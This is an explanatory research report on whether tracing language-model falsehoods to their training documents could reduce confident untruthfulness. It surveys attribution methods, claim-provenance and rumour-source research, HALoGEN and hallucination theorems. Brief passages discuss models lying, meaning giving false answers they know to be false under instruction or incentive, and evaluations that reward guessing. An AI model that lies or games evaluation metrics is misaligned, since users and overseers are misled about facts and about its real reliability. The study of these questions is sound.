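# Can tracing falsehoods to their source corpora reduce confident untruthfulness in language models?

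## What is confident untruthfulness, and what would tracing it involve?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from a training corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. Much of what they state about the world is true, but some is false, and the false statements are often as fluent as the true ones. Confident untruthfulness means stating something false either without a hedge or with a high probability, which the model may put into words or only compute. Researchers more often use the term "hallucination", which is looser and also covers nonsense and summaries that depart from the source text.

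If a model learned a falsehood from particular documents, one proposed remedy is for its developers to find those documents, delete or correct them, and retrain the model. How well this could work depends on how false answers arise.

### Three routes to one wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

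The 3 July answer alone could have arisen in three ways. A web page in the corpus may have given that date, in which case the model learned a false claim. The corpus may instead have held the correct date, or the birthday of some other Kalai, and the model garbled it. Or no document settled the matter, and the model guessed a plausible-looking date. Deleting documents is a natural fix for a learned false claim, but it does nothing for a guess, because there is no false document to delete. If the model garbled a truth, deletion could do harm, because the documents involved are accurate.

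Repeating the question gives some evidence about which of these happened. A model should tend to repeat a learned claim, so three different dates suggest guessing. The same researchers asked GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The real thesis is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The answer has the right university and half the title, and the year is off by one. This looks like a garbled version of the truth, but a good guess based on Kalai's field would look much the same, so the output alone cannot show which it was.

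In this report, a false belief is a falsehood that a model asserts consistently across differently worded questions; "belief" here implies nothing about inner experience. A fabrication is a false statement made when the training data contains neither the false claim nor the correct fact. The birthday answers are probably fabrications, but only someone who can search DeepSeek's corpus could confirm this. Sorting errors by what the corpus contains is itself a research problem.

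*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats an answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, which makes lies a subset of untruths. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures hallucination and lying separately. It defines P(truth) as the sum of the probabilities that a model gives to all correct answers. The probability of hallucination on a simple factual question is then 1 − P(truth). The probability of lying is the same quantity computed when the model has an instruction or an incentive to answer falsely. Deciding whether a model knows something requires a test, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers several. One of them counts a model as believing a statement when the model predicts a training corpus well and could not do so without having absorbed the statement as true.

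When a model lies, giving a wrong answer although it has the right one, the cause is its instructions or incentives. A search for documents that taught it the falsehood would find either nothing or documents that taught it the truth, so tracing could not fix lies.

### How text gets into a model

Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across the whole corpus. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no labels mark sentences as true or false, and that the model sees only examples of fluent language. The model can therefore learn next-word prediction as well from a well-written false page as from a true one.

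Continued pretraining resumes the same training on new documents. Researchers use it to teach models claims whose source they know. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that do not exist, then trained nine open models on the articles for three passes each. When one of these models later answers a question about an invented town correctly, the researchers know which article contains the answer.

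Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use both methods after pretraining, and together they are called post-training. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some of the errors that models copy from false text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The answers users read therefore do not simply reproduce the corpus.

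A model's output can also come from text it receives while answering, such as the user's message or a page that a search tool retrieves. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separates tracing an output to this text from tracing it to training samples. If a chatbot repeats an error from a web page it has just fetched, cleaning the training corpus won't prevent the error.

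### Counting false statements

A response on a test of factual questions can be right, wrong or a refusal to commit. In SimpleQA, a widely used set of short questions, a language model grades these as "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, so very low error rates on it mean little.

The false-statement rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the total number of right and wrong answers. For long responses, researchers can count separate claims instead. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a response such as "I don't know", and the abstention rate is the share of all questions on which a model abstains.

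A model can lower its false-statement rate without learning any new facts. In an invented example, a model answers ten questions, getting six right and four wrong, and its developers then train it to decline five of the ten.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | False-statement rate | Wrong answers as a share of all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 6 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
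| Declines the five with the lowest probability | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Declines five at random | 3 | 2 | 5 | 40% | 20% |

Declining the doubtful questions halves the share of the model's answers that are false, but it also loses two correct answers. Declining questions at random doesn't change that share, but it still halves the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which is what many published "error rates" measure.

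OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, its older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The false-statement rate, which divides wrong answers by answers given, fell less sharply, from 76% to 54%. This improvement came from choosing better when to answer, since the newer model got no more of the questions right.

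Other benchmarks use different denominators. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. A model that never declines and never gives a partly correct answer therefore scores 100% unless it gets everything right, however much it knows. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Rates from different tests can rarely be compared without recalculating them with the same denominator. Anyone who claims that deleting documents made a model more truthful also has to report correct answers and abstentions, because a model that only declined more often would show the same fall in errors.

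Confidence needs to be measured separately from truthfulness. Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses, as a number or in words like "definitely", while internal probability is the probability it computes for the answer it gives. Calibration is how well confidence matches results. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Why training has this effect is a separate question from where the falsehoods come from. Even a well-calibrated model can be confidently untruthful. If it gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and gets ten wrong, it is perfectly calibrated but has still made ten confident false statements.

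### Two meanings of "source"

The "source" of a false answer can mean either the document that states the claim or the document that caused the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that separate research communities had been using "attribution" for each meaning.

A document corroborates a claim, and is called a supporting document, if it states the claim word for word or in paraphrase, or if the claim follows from it. This definition doesn't depend on the model, so any two models that give the same answer have the same supporting documents. Some of these may have appeared years after training ended.

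The causal question is whether a model trained on the full corpus D would differ on the claim from a model trained on D without document s. If it would, s contributed to the claim. Worledge and colleagues distinguish changes in an answer's probability from changes in its meaning. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If leaving out a document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the answer's meaning, but if the answer changes to 3,475,000 metres, it did not, because the two lengths are the same. Training a second model on altered data to see what changes is called counterfactual retraining. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate the effect and call the estimate the document's influence. Methods that score training documents by their contribution to an output are called training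 data attribution.

In practice, the two kinds of source are often different passages. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that the passages stating a fact were often not those that most affected the predictions of a model with 8 billion parameters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without selected material and found that high-influence examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

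The causal definition also has a weakness, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, because leaving out one document at a time can miss the effects of groups. If twenty pages repeat a false date, removing any one of them may change nothing, so none of them counts as a cause under this test, even though the false date may disappear if all twenty are removed. For a widespread rumour, the source worth finding is the whole set of documents that repeat it.

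Li and colleagues aim only to identify support. Their method ranks documents for an auditor to inspect, and they treat the causal question as complementary. The ranking is useful for deciding which documents to read, but it is a weaker basis for deciding which to delete.

Asking a model what shaped its answer can't reliably replace tracing. In an experiment in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), researchers gave a model a passage with each question, then asked whether the passage had shaped its answer. Before any special training, the model answered yes in 98% of cases where the passage had made a difference and in 65% of cases where it had not.

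### What has to go right

Removing training text can reduce false statements only if the falsehood has a source in the corpus, someone can find that source, and taking it out improves the model's answer.

The last of these is easy to take for granted. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", describes two ways retraining a model without certain documents can fall short. The model may give another plausible wrong answer because it has lost evidence the documents supplied, or it may give the same answer as before because the information survives elsewhere in the corpus. Only a true answer or an abstention should count as success, so changing a false birthday from 3 July to 15 June, which is also false, is no improvement. Replacing a false sentence with the correct one may work better than deleting it, since this gives the model the correct fact to learn.

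The possible reduction is then a product of three shares:

reduction = (share of false statements with a source) × (share of those whose source tracing finds) × (share of those that removal fixes)

Each share is a fraction of the cases counted by the previous one, so the formula does not assume that the three are independent. To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them false, and 30% of the falsehoods, or 60, have a source. Tracing finds the source for half of these, or 30, and removal corrects 40% of the 30, or 12. This reduces falsehoods by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If all 12 answers become true, the false-statement rate falls from 20% to 18.8%.

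In this example, improving the tracing method alone could yield at most 24 corrections, and even perfect tracing and perfect removal would correct only 60 falsehoods. The shares also depend on what people ask. Nearly every falsehood might have a source if the questions are about popular myths, but hardly any would if they are about obscure birthdays.

The product does not account for correct answers that the model loses. Documents that contain a false claim usually contain true ones as well, and deleting the documents may make the model lose both. If deleting the documents behind the twelve corrected statements also made thirteen right answers wrong, the model would give 201 false answers, up from 200.

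## How do misinformation researchers trace a claim to its origin?

Fact-checkers often want to know where a claim began as well as whether it is false. Since about 2010, computer scientists have been trying to automate parts of this work. They want to recover claim provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how it changed as it spread. Their methods were designed for claims that people post and publish, but they might also help to trace claims in a language model's output.

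### Provenance graphs

Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, gave the first formal definition of provenance for claims in ordinary language. Their running example is the false claim "Facebook soon plans to charge fees to users of the social network". The fact-checking site Snopes traced it to National Report, a fake news site that had originally written only that Facebook could cease to exist if it did nothing about its rising costs. Other versions of the claim mention a fee of $2.99 a month.

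A provenance graph sets out such a history as nodes and arrows. Each node pairs a source with a statement that the source made. An arrow runs from an earlier statement to a later one that it influenced, and the claim under investigation sits at the end, with no arrows leading out of it. Each arrow has a label for how the later statement derives from the earlier one:

- "identical" for a quotation
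- "paraphrased" for the same statement in other words
- "textually entailed" if the earlier statement supports the later one
- "motivated" if the earlier statement prompted the later one without supporting it, which includes prompting someone to deny it

To build the graph, the system first searches for sentences that resemble the claim, keeping only pages published before the document that contains the claim. It then works out who is making the claim, since a page may make it directly or report that someone else did. A grammar tool lists everyone in the passage who performs an action, and the system writes a test sentence for each of them, such as "National Report claims that Facebook will charge its users". The language model BERT then judges whether the passage entails the test sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage would also accept the sentence. Finally, the system merges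 different names for the same source, such as "NY Post" and nypost.com, and classifiers label the relation between each pair of statements.

Entailment is good at linking different wordings of a claim, but it can't show whether one page influenced another. If one page says that using Facebook will cost money and a later page says the same, the second may have copied the first, or both may have copied a third. The arrows in a finished graph are therefore guesses based on wording and dates.

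Zhang and colleagues tested a system that extracts speakers from text on MPQA, a set of 535 documents in which annotators had marked who holds which opinion. The system found 81% of the speakers the annotators had marked, and 72% of the speakers it named were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.76, compared with 0.40 for a model that labelled the text word by word.

For the other test, they took 495 questions from FactCheck.org, built a graph for each from Google's top ten results, and treated each source's position as a vote on whether the claim was true. Counting only the sources at the start of each graph gave more accurate verdicts than counting every article, because articles that repeat the same report then count as one vote. Neither test compared the start of a graph with a known origin, so the scores don't measure how often the method finds a claim's origin.

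### Finding the articles behind an article

The 2020 system could name a website, such as cbsnews.com, but not the specific page. A year later, in *What is Your Article Based On?*, Zhang, Ives and Roth tried to find the exact pages a writer had used. They built a dataset, Politi-Prov, from 1,765 articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each article ends with a list of its sources, 9.8 on average, so the researchers could check their results against that list.

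Their method first picks out the sentences most likely to rest on outside information. One such sentence mentions a briefing that President Trump and the coronavirus task force gave on 29 March 2020. A web search for that sentence mostly returns popular news stories about the same subject. A second model therefore predicts the source's website, title and date from the surrounding text and the first few search results, and the system searches for those instead. The last step chooses among the candidates for all the sentences together, favouring those with related websites and titles because writers tend to return to the same sources.

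When the researchers took Google's top result for each sentence, they recovered 6.7% of the listed sources. Accepting any of the top five results raised this to 15%, and using the generated queries, with five guesses per sentence, raised it to about 21%. Even when the researchers supplied the true website, title and date of each source, the method recovered only about 37%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the search itself, since Google's top five results often omitted the right page even when the query contained its title. PolitiFact's journalists also name their sources in the text, which people who spread rumours seldom do.

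### Matching a claim to an existing fact-check

False claims recur, so fact-checkers can save time by finding out whether someone has already checked a claim. According to *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), Shaar and colleagues introduced this task in 2020. Early systems represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and ranked fact-checks by how close their numbers were to the new claim's. Later systems added entailment models, and recent ones use large language models to rank the fact-checks.

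A 2025 competition, SemEval Task 7, tested how well systems match social media posts to existing fact-checks. Its data pairs tens of thousands of posts with a collection of over 200,000 fact-checks in nearly 40 languages (*UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, 2025). The main measure, Success@10, is the share of posts for which at least one correct fact-check appears in the top ten results (*QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, 2025). The system in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), which used small models, scored 92% on the multilingual track, placing tenth, and 80% on the cross-lingual track, placing fifth.

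These scores are far higher than those on Politi-Prov, but the task is easier because the answer is always in a known collection and any correct match counts. Claim matching also finds a verdict on the claim rather than its origin, although the fact-check may describe the origin, as the Snopes page on Facebook's fees does. A task in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), another fact-checking competition, comes closer to finding provenance. Competitors get a claim from the web that refers only informally to scientific work, and have to find that work.

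### Locating a rumour's origin in a network

A different line of research ignores the wording of a claim and looks only at who has passed it on. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, assumed that an investigator knows which accounts are connected and which of them have the rumour, but not when each received it. They proposed a score, rumour centrality, which counts the orders in which the rumour could have spread if it had started at a given account. In a network without loops, the score of account v is

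R(v) = n! / (product of the subtree sizes of all n accounts)

Here n is the number of accounts that have the rumour. If v is the source, an account's subtree size is the number of accounts the rumour can reach only through it, plus the account itself.

Suppose three accounts, A, B and C, form a line with B in the middle. If B started the rumour, B's subtree contains all three accounts, and the subtrees of A and C contain one each. B's score is therefore 3!/(3 × 1 × 1) = 2, which matches the two possible orders of spread (B, A, C and B, C, A). If A started it, the rumour had to reach C through B, so A's score is 3!/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1. By symmetry, C also scores 1, so the method picks B as the origin.

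If every account has the same number of contacts and the network has no loops, all these orders are equally likely, so dividing an account's score by the total gives the probability that it is the source. Two of the four possible orders start at B, so guessing B is right half the time. On a line of five accounts, the scores are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so the middle account is the true source in only 6 cases out of 16. Shah and Zaman proved that the chance of finding the source approaches zero as the line grows.

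The source is easier to find in a branching network because the added structure provides more clues. If each account has three contacts, the chance of finding the source settles at 25% however far the rumour spreads. With more contacts, the chance still can't exceed 50%, because once a second account has the rumour, the network looks the same from both. Detection is nearly certain on some trees that grow more slowly. For networks with loops, the researchers used an approximation and ran simulations in which a rumour reached 400 accounts. They found the exact source 16% of the time on an artificial "small-world" network and 3% of the time on one with the layout of the US power grid, although their guesses were often only a few links away. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011) extended the theory to irregular trees.

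Newer methods learn from simulated outbreaks. Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection*, compared several on outbreaks simulated over six real contact networks of 34 to 327 members. The best, a neural network that passes information between neighbouring members, had the true source among its top five guesses in 48% to 73% of outbreaks, depending on the network. Guessing at random among the members who had been infected achieved 27% to 42%, so the gain is modest on such small networks. Accuracy fell as outbreaks ran longer. The method was given the full network, the state of every member and, in most of the experiments, the time since the outbreak began.

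Real platforms rarely provide that much information. Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Source Detection in Complex Networks* that even a complete set of collected posts may miss earlier posts or a period when the claim circulated on another platform, and that the first reported case may not be the source. The assumption that a source is near the centre can also fail. Ali and colleagues, who studied real Twitter rumours about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election, argue in *Generalized Local Prominence for Source Detection* that the source may be far from the centre.

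### What carries over to a training corpus

Developers often strip the links and publication dates from web pages when preparing a training corpus, and nothing in the corpus records which author had read which page. Without this information, only some of the methods above are usable.

| Method | What it relies on | Can a developer use it on a training corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim matching | The text of the claim and of the documents | Yes |
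| Textual entailment | The same | Yes, once a cheaper search has narrowed the field |
| Ordering of versions in a provenance graph | Publication dates | Only if the corpus keeps them |
| Politi-Prov method | A search engine, titles, websites and dates | In part |
| Rumour-source detection | A known network and a record of who has the rumour | Rarely |

Claim matching could find documents that state a falsehood in words very different from the model's, and entailment could then separate those that assert it from those that deny it. But high scores on existing tests don't guarantee success at this. Removing a falsehood requires finding all the documents that state it, whereas Success@10 requires only one correct match, so a system could score 92% and still miss most of the copies.

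Even if the dates survived, the origin of a claim might be the wrong thing to look for. A model could have learned National Report's story from thousands of pages that repeated it, even if the original article was never in its corpus. Provenance graphs reduce such copies to one independent source, which makes sense for deciding whether a claim is true but hides the pages a developer would need to remove.

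A model might also pick up a falsehood from pages that debunk it, because those pages usually repeat it. A similarity search would return the Snopes page along with the hoax, and deleting both would remove the correction. It is therefore worth keeping the distinction provenance graphs make between text that supports a claim and text that contradicts it, though this doesn't show what a model learned from the text.

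These methods also assume that the claim has a source. Rumour centrality always ranks some account highest, and a search for the ten closest documents returns ten. If a model has fabricated a birthday, a similarity search will still return pages about birthdays, and someone could easily mistake one of them for the source.

### An attempt to trace model errors

*HART* (Liang, March 2026) applies claim tracing to mistakes in long answers from two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with web search, marked the false passages, ChatGPT 5.1 selected evidence about each from Wikipedia and official websites, and people reviewed the annotations. Given a false passage, HART writes several search queries, retrieves the closest texts from the pooled evidence and ranks them with a second model.

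The top result was the text the annotators chose, or one close enough in meaning, for 80% of the false passages from Qwen and 75% of those from Mistral, compared with 11% and 10% for a standard keyword search. The pool of 34,943 texts was drawn entirely from the annotations, so it contained suitable evidence.

HART retrieves outside evidence chosen to show what the facts are. It never searches the models' training data, although the paper describes the method as tracing the origins of hallucinations. The evidence usually contradicts what the model said, and it doesn't show which documents the model learned the error from.

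HART also assigns each error a mechanism, such as confusing two entities or "fabrication heuristic", the label for about 84% of the false passages from both models. The annotators chose these labels without access to the training data, so the labels don't show that the corpus lacked the false claim. The classifier that predicts the mechanism was right 83% of the time, about as often as if it had always chosen the most common label.

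HART's evidence could still help a developer replace a false sentence with a true one, because it supplies the correct fact. The developer would need another method to find the false sentence in the corpus.

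## How many false statements have a source in the training data?

To count the errors that have a source, researchers must collect a model's false statements and search its training data for each one. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) did this for several kinds of error, and the results varied too much between tasks for a single percentage to describe them.

### Sorting errors by what the corpus contains

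HALoGEN is a set of 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, including writing code, summarising news articles and finding scientific references. Some prompts have no good answer, such as a request to describe the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. The researchers collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and split each one into units they could check separately. For example, they looked up software packages in the Python Package Index and references in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. For GPT-4, 3% of the units in its summaries were false, compared with 86% in its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification.

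They then sorted samples of these errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact is in the training data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact is in the training data, or the model has taken a fact out of context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one is there, which makes the error a fabrication.

An error can belong to both A and B. For example, a corpus might contain news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii as well as conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya.

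| Errors traced | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code packages | 367 names from eight models | 48% of the names appear in the corpus (type B) |
| Senators' education | 500 questions, six models | The correct college is usually in the corpus (type A) |
| Meetings that never happened | 100 errors from each of three models | The two names rarely appear in the same document (few type B) |
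| Summaries | 100 false statements | 83% misread the supplied article, 17% added an outside fact |
| Simplified texts | 49 statements with a checkable term | 65% of the terms appear in the corpus |

The share of invented package names found in the corpus ranged from 38% for OLMo, an open model, to 72% for Llama-3-70B. But when the researchers read the documents behind a few of the names, they mostly found sound code. Some names belonged to files inside a programmer's own project, and others to outdated packages or programs in other languages. One "invented" name, rest_framework, is a real module that programmers install under a different name. Deleting these documents would remove useful code without removing any falsehood.

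For senators, the model had to say whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college. The true answer was always no, so a model that said yes had to credit some senator with the wrong college. The Llama models often did this even though the corpus included where the senator had actually studied.

Few invented meetings counted as type B errors, even though the test was lenient. An invented meeting qualified if both people's names appeared anywhere in the same document, whether or not the document mentioned a meeting.

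Most errors in the summaries came from misreading an article the model had just been given, so the training data was not the obvious place to look for their source. The researchers examined 50 more errors from OLMo, the model that added most of the unsupported facts. For each added fact that could have had a source, they searched ten relevant training documents, and they found no support for any of these facts. The 65% figure for simplified texts means little here, because a corpus can easily contain a term without containing the false statement that uses it.

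None of these case studies covered popular myths. Some HALoGEN prompts ask for references to support a myth, but the researchers did not trace the references the models gave.

### What a match in the corpus proves

Of the models whose errors the researchers traced, only OLMo had public training data. For the Llama models they searched C4, a public collection of web pages, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, another such collection. The Llama models may not have been trained on every page in C4, and Meta's own data may have contained falsehoods that C4 lacks. The researchers also searched for facts as the models had stated them, so they could miss a claim that a document only implied.

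Even an exact match in the right corpus does not prove that the page caused the error. For example, GPT-4 invented a package called "old_module". That name probably appears in many programs, but a model could also produce it from ordinary naming habits without having learned it from any of them. A model could also guess a wrong birthday that happens to match a mistake on some web page. Counterfactual retraining could settle whether the page caused the error, but Ravichander and colleagues left such experiments to future work.

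None of the models they tested is newer than Llama 3, from 2024. Repeating the count on current commercial models is difficult because their developers rarely publish the training data. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a test that does not require access to training data. They described one of two similar scientists, included a fact that ruled out the other, and asked the model which one fitted the description. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. The questions were designed to confuse, so these are not everyday error rates. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist but answered the separate questions correctly, which suggests that it had learned the facts but failed to apply them.

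Hu and colleagues think that common associations in the training data override the details of the question. In one of their examples, many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because people usually walk such short distances. If this explanation is right, the error comes from a very large number of accurate documents.

Other evidence suggests that errors are more common where the training data is sparse. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared questions by how often their phrases appear in the model's pretraining corpus. On average, the model gave fewer false answers to questions whose phrases appeared more often.

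### Why a corpus without errors still produces them

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training document is true. In their argument, they link writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them.

They start with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The recognition test draws half its examples from the training text, all of them valid, and the other half at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and as rejecting it otherwise. The share of the test it gets wrong is its misclassification rate. The bound is then

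error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The model accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

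If the model rejects true statements, it has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as a group the same total probability as they have in the training text. The true ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that total must belong to false statements.

The bound can be tight, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model must give the birthdays of people it has never read about, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and is wrong on the true ones, which make up half the test. The bound gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

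### Facts that appear once

Predicting how often this happens requires knowing how many facts are missing from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing, the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others.

Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Of these, 800 are repeated mentions of famous people's birthdays, and the other 200 are of people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. The model can only guess at these and will be right about once in 365 tries, so it will get nearly 20% of all the questions wrong.

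The 200 obituaries indicate how many other birthdays are missing, but they don't cause these errors. The model may have learned every one of them correctly, and deleting the obituaries would make matters worse.

The full theorem subtracts several terms from the singleton rate. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion, so the often-quoted "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large corpora. Models rarely get facts wrong when those facts appear many times, such as the capitals of countries. The singleton rate for these facts is close to zero, so the theorem gives no useful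 minimum.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem applies to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no errors, and that questions resemble the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more realistic conditions to increase the number of errors.

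The calibration term matters more, because a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood but is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucinations are inevitable. Pretraining pushes a model towards them, but later training can teach it to abstain. This has only partly worked, they argue, because most tests reward guessing.

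The singleton result extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and published criticism has focused on the earlier version. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the earlier theorem doesn't define truth independently of the source of the documents. A "fact" is any statement that source could produce, so a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that appears nowhere in Wikipedia. They also proved that, under the earlier theorem's main assumptions, any model that makes statements outside its training data will, with high probability, make some false ones, even if it isn't calibrated.

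Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If they were, discovery would be practically impossible, but in science existing data often makes some untested ideas more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied how many of the training facts appeared only once. The models trained with more of these one-off facts made more correct new predictions. The objection limits how far the theorem applies to subjects with patterns to learn, but has little effect on how it applies to birthdays.

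*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports that, in controlled simulations, false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the errors, without removing any text.

Invented references fit the theorem poorly. Publications usually appear in many places, such as CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented them. When the HALoGEN researchers asked models for references to support false claims, a third of the titles from GPT-4 did not exist, and for several other models the share was about three-quarters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause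 is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. On this account too, the error does not come from a false document.

### Falsehoods that models learn by imitation

The theorem leaves out false training text, which Kalai and colleagues list as a separate cause of errors under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". The classic study of this cause is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, so a model that gives one has learned its training text well.

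TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Non-answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

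Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The small models did better partly because their answers gave less information.

Badly worded questions could also have made larger models score lower, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference, as one would expect if the models had learned the myths. Lin and colleagues had also discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021) noted that the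 trend also appeared in the other model families.

This evidence comes from the models' behaviour, not from a search of their training data. Some of the false answers may have come from text not meant as fact. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. A developer who traced that answer would find fiction and discussions of fiction, and would have little reason to delete either.

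Lin and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would help more than making models bigger. They later added results for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. These systems did better but still scored far below humans. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) still listed the original result as a case of "unwanted imitation", but post-training has since reduced errors of this kind. Larger models are also not always less truthful. In HALoGEN, larger Llama models usually made fewer errors than smaller ones on tasks that called for an answer. The 2021 finding is best read as evidence of what next-word prediction does when popular text is wrong. Scores on the test are now harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for five years and newer models may have trained on them.

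### Which falsehoods are worth tracing

Popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories are the falsehoods most likely to have a source in the training data, because many pages assert them and models repeat them across different wordings. Propaganda should be similar if a campaign has placed many copies of a claim online, although none of these studies tested it. Copied errors, such as a wrong date that spreads from one reference site to others, may also have a source there. There may be only a few copies of each error, which would make them harder to find but easier to correct.

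Invented citations and errors about rare facts are poor candidates for tracing because they usually don't come from a false document. For garbled facts, such as the senators' colleges, a search may find only accurate pages.

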